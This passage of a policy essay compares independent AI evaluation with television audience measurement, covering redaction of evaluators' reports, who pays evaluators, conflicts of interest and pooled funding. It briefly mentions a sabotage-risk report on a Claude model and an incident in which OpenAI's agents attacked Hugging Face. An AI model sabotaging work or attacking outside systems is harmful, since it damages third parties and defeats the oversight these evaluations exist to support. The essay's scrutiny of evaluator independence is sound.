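| Secret test questions | All of them | Those it needs to repeat a test | Questions the evaluator has retired |
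| Findings | The full report | The full report | Conclusions, limits and a description of what is missing |

Copying the MRC's secrecy would be a mistake for AI, because AI evaluation lacks a similar group of confidential readers. The MRC's readers include advertisers, who lose money when ratings are too high, and broadcasters, who lose money when ratings are too low. At Anthropic, the main outside readers of the unpublished evidence are evaluators the company invited. Rival developers would read it closely, but Anthropic would be least willing to show them its training methods. The second evaluator and the overseer would have to examine the evidence as skeptically as advertisers and broadcasters examine ratings.

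AI evaluation also has fewer settled methods than audience measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature when companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could verify or refute. If evaluators must rely on judgment, other researchers need to see enough evidence to challenge that judgment, and those arguments can lead to standards. People have understood the basic methods of sampling households for decades, so an accountant can check a ratings panel in private without slowing the field's progress.

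Tiered access has its own drawbacks. METR acknowledged that disclosure could discourage companies from looking for risks, and confidentiality reduces that problem. An overseer could reduce it further by requiring certain tests, so that a company couldn't protect itself by not running them. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. A government that reads the evidence may use it for purposes other than safety, as India's ministry did with its power over ratings.

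The public tier should at least show readers what the evidence does not cover. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to come with a record of the version tested, the uses it covers, the parts the evaluator did not review, and how those omissions limit the conclusion. METR and Apollo can already disclose much of this under their agreements. This information reveals few secrets, and it would have helped YouTube's advertisers too.

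The hardest decision is who rules on a disputed redaction. Anthropic makes the ruling itself, and an evaluator that objects too often may worry that it won't be invited back. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions in its pilot with four companies, and the published report leaves out some unflattering claims. An overseer that could read the full text and overrule the developer would remove much of the pressure on evaluators not to object.

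Outsiders have already done part of that job. In March 2026, when Anthropic removed five passages from a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the originals and checked the reason given for each. Four were labelled intellectual property, although one of those contained only commercially sensitive information. METR would have described the fifth as concerning operational security as well as public safety. It concluded that publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one. METR could comment on the redactions but not reverse them. These redactions did little harm, and the power to reverse redactions would have mattered more in November.

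## Who pays the measurer, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

Broadcasters and advertisers both pay for audience ratings, but broadcasters benefit from overestimates and advertisers from underestimates. AI evaluators usually get their money from charities or from the developer whose models they test. A developer that can remove passages from an evaluator's report already has some influence over the evaluator, and paying the evaluator gives the developer more.

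### How the money moves in ratings

Broadcasters, agencies and advertisers pay Nielsen for its ratings. Nielsen pays the MRC for the cost of its audits, the MRC pays the accountants, and members' dues cover the MRC's other expenses. Ivie told Congress in 2009 that ratings firms paid the MRC only the direct cost of audits, and that dues were its only revenue. The broadcasters' 1963 plan would have cost the ratings firms less, because the users of ratings would have paid the auditors.

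Because the MRC hires the accountants, a ratings firm can't choose a lenient auditor or reward one with more audits. The MRC doesn't earn more if it grants accreditation, or lose dues from a ratings firm if it refuses. Ratings firms also sell to both buyers and sellers of advertising, so a firm that inflates its figures to please broadcasters risks angering agencies.

These arrangements don't address the voters' own interests. If a network sells $2 billion of advertising a year, a new method that raised its ratings by 5% would bring in about $100 million more, if the price per viewer stayed the same. The MRC's by-laws generally require each director to be an employee of the member that appoints them. A director may therefore vote on a change worth far more to their employer than the $12,500 it paid in dues in 2009.

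### What the Code counts as a conflict

The MRC's Voluntary Code of Conduct acknowledges that members "may have commercial interests in the outcome of accreditation proceedings." It asks them to be objective anyway and to use their best efforts to avoid conflicts of interest.

The Code defines a conflict as a business relationship between a member and a ratings firm, or another situation, that could impair either one's objectivity. Being a subscriber or negotiating a contract in the routine way doesn't count. Its examples are shared ownership, joint marketing, lawsuits, and disputes that the MRC's staff consider outside normal business practice, such as when a customer stops paying or a ratings firm cuts off a customer's data. A member should report a possible conflict, its own or someone else's, and recommend how to handle it. The executive director decides after consulting the MRC's executive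 committee, which settles any disagreement.

The exclusion for subscribers covers the most common conflict in the ratings business. It was probably unavoidable, because broadcasters and agencies were unlikely to sign a definition that disqualified them all. TelevisionWeek's *MRC Advocates Voluntary Code* (2005) reported that Ivie was trying to get both sides of the people meter dispute to sign by October 15 of that year, but the board did not adopt the Code until December 2008.

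The Code would have treated companies with similar interests unequally in the earlier disputes, depending on how they pursued those interests. In 2004, Fox's owner paid for a public campaign against Nielsen's local people meters. The MRC's staff could have called that a dispute outside normal business practice and treated Fox as conflicted. A broadcaster that had lost just as many viewers under the new meters but complained only in meetings would have kept its vote, as would the cable channels that gained viewers.

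Cumulus sued Nielsen over Nielsen's sales terms and won a preliminary injunction. Under the Code, a member in such a lawsuit has a conflict of interest, even if the ratings firm is at fault. A ratings firm could also create a conflict for a critic by denying it data.

The exemption that let subscribers vote was useful in 2021. If every member whose revenue depended on ratings had stayed out of the vote to suspend Nielsen's accreditation, few or none could have taken part. The networks had lost money from Nielsen's pandemic undercount and were pressing for action, but the recalculated ratings confirmed that their complaint was valid.

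The MRC allows a member with a "vested interest" to join a review meeting but not vote. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, is stricter. Council members with a direct financial interest in an item should leave the room while the others discuss it. The MRC's rule keeps useful knowledge in the discussion, but a member with a conflict may still influence several other members' votes. Outsiders can't check for this because the MRC doesn't reveal how individual members voted.

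The by-laws also forbid members from funding public advertising campaigns or demonstrations designed to influence whether people take part in surveys, unless the MRC approves them. This version dates from June 2005, and the rule looks like a response to the campaign against the people meters. The rule protects the panels but doesn't stop a member from attacking a ratings firm in the trade press or lobbying Congress.

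Balancing the votes would be a better safeguard for a body like the MRC than recusal, which works when one or two members have an unusual stake. When everyone has a stake, giving buyers and sellers equal weight would at least keep either side from deciding alone. In 2004, five media groups had more than twice as many votes as all the advertising agencies together.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

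The announcement said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic's candor is welcome, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. As a user, Accenture would struggle to qualify as a third party under the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A harsh finding could delay a model that Accenture's programmers want. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report from it might make them hesitate.

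On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for embedded evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that do no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. Accenture's use of Claude Code appears to break the condition on other business. That condition is sensible, though many of the letter's supporters work in the field and may compete with Accenture for evaluation work.

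A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It named METR, Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators Anthropic was working with, but did not describe them further. Anthropic could argue that Accenture is too large to depend on any one client, whereas a small nonprofit might close if it lost one.

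Enron's collapse is a reason to doubt that an auditor's size is enough to keep it independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, but even at a firm with thousands of clients, the partners in charge of one account can depend heavily on that account.

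Consulting increases an evaluator's temptation to soften a critical report. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from evaluating a developer, and publishing a critical report would raise its chance of losing the client by 10 percentage points. Publishing would cost the firm an expected $200,000 a year. If the firm also sells the developer $20 million of advice a year, the expected cost rises to $2.2 million.

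### Free credits

METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits that OpenAI provided for its models. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000, because a developer can normally supply them for less than their list price. The saving is still large for a nonprofit. An evaluator that has to ask for credits each time may worry that the next request will be refused, as Adan and colleagues warned about researchers who rely on donated computing.

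If METR paid for the credits, they would no longer be a gift, but OpenAI would still be the supplier. METR could have used a competitor's model instead, but OpenAI might not have wanted its internal records to pass through a rival's computers. If models from one family share blind spots, an OpenAI model reading the records may also overlook the same things as the one that caused the incident. METR could avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, if that model were good enough.

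A developer can reduce the financial pressure by promising in advance a fixed amount of credit that it can't withdraw after a critical report. The desks and equipment that Anthropic provides for METR's six embedded staff create a similar but smaller dependence, and are worth little compared with the access that comes with them.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with money from OpenAI. OpenAI also received most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, around when OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model.

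Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. Epoch also admitted it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

When OpenAI announced its own score, readers did not know that it had paid for the test and held most of the answers. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Disclosure would not have removed OpenAI's advantage, but readers could have treated the score with more caution.

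A small set of withheld problems is also a weak check. Suppose the sponsor has 250 problems and the evaluator withholds 50 of similar difficulty. If a model's true accuracy is 25%, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)), or about 6.7 percentage points. Training on the sponsor's 250 problems would have to raise the score on them by about 13 points for the difference to be clearly larger than chance would produce.

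A ban on company sponsorship would have avoided the problem, but FrontierMath might then never have existed. Benchmark makers earn only part of the value their work creates, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to pay for a hard test. A sponsor could accept a contract that lets the benchmark maker disclose the sponsorship from the start and withhold the answers from the sponsor.

### Shares, jobs and friends

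An evaluator can have a financial stake in a developer without being paid by it. Koivula and Tlaie note that some people with the right skills may come from AI companies, and that they usually can't sell their shares for some time. Someone holding $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 5%. Anthropic's rule against equity addresses this conflict if it covers every team member as well as the organization.

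Donors can have shares too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines Holden Karnofsky, a founder of what is now Coefficient Giving, a dominant funder of AI safety work. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The paper found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but it also found no mechanism to prevent such influence. An evaluator who has never taken money from Anthropic could still worry about offending a funder with close ties to it.

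People also move between these organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples from the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Guidelight's head used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor and worked for a philanthropic funder. A METR board member had been a founding advisor at Transluce. An evaluator whose head came from a lab or funder might be sympathetic to that organization. Two evaluators that share people may also share assumptions, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

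The ratings business has never treated past employment as disqualifying. Ceril Shagrin, for example, worked on the people meter at Nielsen and later chaired the MRC's television committee. The Code's examples of conflicts do not include former jobs.

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." It also said that it worked in a shared research center that hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges credits METR for its candor but argues that under the rules for accountants it would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict.

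It is fair to hold evaluators to the standard set for accountants, but accounting has many more qualified people. Suppose three in ten of an evaluator's staff have a close tie to a given developer. A team of six chosen at random would have only a 12% chance of including nobody with such a tie. The evaluator could do much better by asking about ties before choosing the team. It could also publish how many people on each review have ties to the developer. Readers would learn more from that number than from a statement that "some" staff have ties.

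### What AEF-1 leaves out

People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum replied to Bak-Coleman's criticism by pointing him to AEF-1, the group's standard for independent evaluations. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) answered that the standard had large loopholes. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organization. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

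According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard is also weak on ties to family, friends and colleagues, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor owns in it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

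Most of these gaps look fixable. An evaluator could ask its staff about jobs in the past two years and forbid them to discuss employment with a developer during an evaluation. It could ask major donors to declare their holdings. The MRC's Code already goes further on shared ownership, which it counts as a conflict in itself.

Bak-Coleman's other objection is harder to answer, because AEF-1 can't remove the fear that a developer will refuse to work with a critical evaluator again. The developer controls access, so no promise by the evaluator could remove that fear.

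### Which remedies work?

| Remedy | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflict or cost it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties, such as a secret sponsor | Readers may assume that a disclosed tie is harmless |
| Recusal | Decisions by people with an unusual personal stake | The people who remain may know less, or share a different interest |
| Ban on selling advice | Fear of losing a larger consulting contract | The evaluator depends more on evaluation fees |
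| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to pick a lenient evaluator | The evaluator has a reason to please whoever assigns the work |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Dependence on payments from one developer | The fund may become every evaluator's main customer |

Every AI evaluator could start disclosing its financial ties now, at little expense. The disclosures should cover fees, credits, equipment and donors' holdings. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory, and they propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A waiting period would make it harder for AI companies to reward an evaluator with a job, but it might discourage experts from joining a field that already has too few. Paying evaluators during the wait would reduce that risk but add expense.

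A ban on selling advice would affect more than Accenture. Arena sells detailed analysis to the developers it ranks, so a strict ban would end that source of income. Goodfire, whose work at OpenAI is close to consulting, could not also certify OpenAI's safety. The ban makes most sense for work that a law requires or that the public will rely on, and developers could still buy advice from someone else.

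Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays it. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. Letting developers choose among evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. If three evaluators each mistakenly approve an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favorable report has a 27% chance of getting an unsafe model approved.

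A company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a "skilled person" review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. The MRC uses a similar arrangement for its accountants. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have each very large developer hire its own licensed evaluator, so developers would still have an incentive to shop for a lenient one.

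### How a pooled fund would work

Two proposals would collect money from AI companies and let someone else hire the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggested in 2025 that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compared to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and rotate evaluators so that none worked with the same company for too long.

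Even the top of that range is much less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its project with Accenture. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic's covers building capacity as well as doing evaluations, but the gap suggests that leading developers could afford a larger fund.

This plan's weakness is that companies would contribute voluntarily. A developer that disliked its evaluations could stop paying, and one that never joined would still benefit from greater public trust in AI. The ratings laboratory SMART ran into a similar problem when some of the most successful companies let others pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is better protected because its initial $130 million, spread over six years, came through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board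 relies on Meta to add money later.

They would therefore make payment compulsory by law, as it is for the American public companies that finance the PCAOB. Developers would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their systems needed. A fund administrator would hire and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. An independent committee would choose among evaluators' written plans, judging their technical quality and security before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the replacement.

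The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed milestones, whatever it found. It could not pay extra for a favorable result, or for finding more failures, since that would encourage evaluators to report many trivial faults. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto. This would pay for the kind of second opinion that American networks stopped buying after SMART closed.

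Pooling removes the link between one developer's payment and one report, but all the contributors would still prefer low fees and easy tests. Audience ratings differ in that both buyers and sellers pay for them. Kalkar and colleagues try to address the developers' shared interest by keeping them out of the fund's management and having a publicly accountable body approve its budget, though developers could still lobby that body.

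The administrator would also gain much power. If it supplied most of an evaluator's income, the evaluator might avoid methods or conclusions that the administrator disliked. Kalkar and colleagues propose governing the fund separately but placing it under the body that designates and reviews evaluators. That body might hesitate to criticize an evaluator that its own fund had chosen. A fully separate fund would avoid this, though it would need its own experts. Charities and universities should remain free to pay for tests, so that an evaluator rejected by the fund could still publish.

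Public money would further reduce evaluators' dependence on developers, but a government that pays for evaluations could favor evaluators who support its plans for the AI industry. India's ministry used its power over ratings to punish news coverage it disliked. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, offers a compromise by taking money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers, while its research and review committees work independently of both. Like ratings, the institute benefits from having funders who do not all want the same answer.

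None of these funding plans would give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Developers that can refuse access can effectively reject the fund's choice of evaluator. A law that creates a compulsory fund would therefore also need to require developers to give access to the evaluators the fund assigns, on terms that do not depend on what those evaluators have published before.
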